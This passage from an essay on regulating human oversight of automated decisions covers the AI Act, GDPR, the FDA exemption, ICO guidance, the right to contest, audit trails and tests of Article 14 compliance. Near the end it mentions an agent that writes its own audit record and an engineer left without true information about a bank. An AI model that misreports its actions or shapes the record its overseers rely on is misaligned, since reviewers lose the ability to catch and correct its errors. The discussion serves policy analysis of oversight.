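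The AI Act and the GDPR give individual reviewers some protection from blame, because they place duties on companies and public bodies instead. An employer can still blame the reviewer internally. The FDA's exemption comes closer to what Elish describes, because it excludes software from device regulation on the understanding that the clinician will rely on their own judgement.

### What regulators can say in reply

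Regulators can reply that oversight rules do more than catch errors in advance. Without them, a person who received a wrong decision might find that nobody has the power to change it. The ICO's draft requires reviewers to have real authority to alter a decision, which at least rules out reviewers who can only approve.

The right to contest a decision is probably the best part of this reply, because it brings in evidence that the machine didn't produce. The loan applicant has the letter about the repaid debt and a strong reason to show it to a reviewer. The ICO says reviewers should consider such additional evidence along with the data the system used. They then have evidence from someone who wants the decision overturned, which the original approver lacked.

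People can contest a decision effectively only if they know how the system reached it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a woman in Austria whose mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of how the system actually used their data.

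But contesting a decision works only when somebody notices the harm and objects. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. An applicant who wrongly gets a loan won't complain, and neither will anyone harmed by a backdoor they don't know about. The shop's customers would notice a double charge, but only after paying it.

A detailed enough record helps with both of the critics' complaints. The ICO recommends an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. Hopkins would also tie each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. With such a record, an investigator could see that the engineer never had information about the real bank, and the blame might move to whoever designed the process. But if the agent writes the record, the investigator has to rely on the agent's account, as the engineer did.

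None of this meets Green's demand for evidence that the oversight works, but regulators could still ask for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A company could pass a checklist by having a stop button, a trained overseer and a warning about automation bias, even if the overseer caught no errors. An experiment with planted errors would cost more and would have to be repeated when the system changed. Regulators have until December 2027 to decide which tests they will accept for the uses listed in Annex III.
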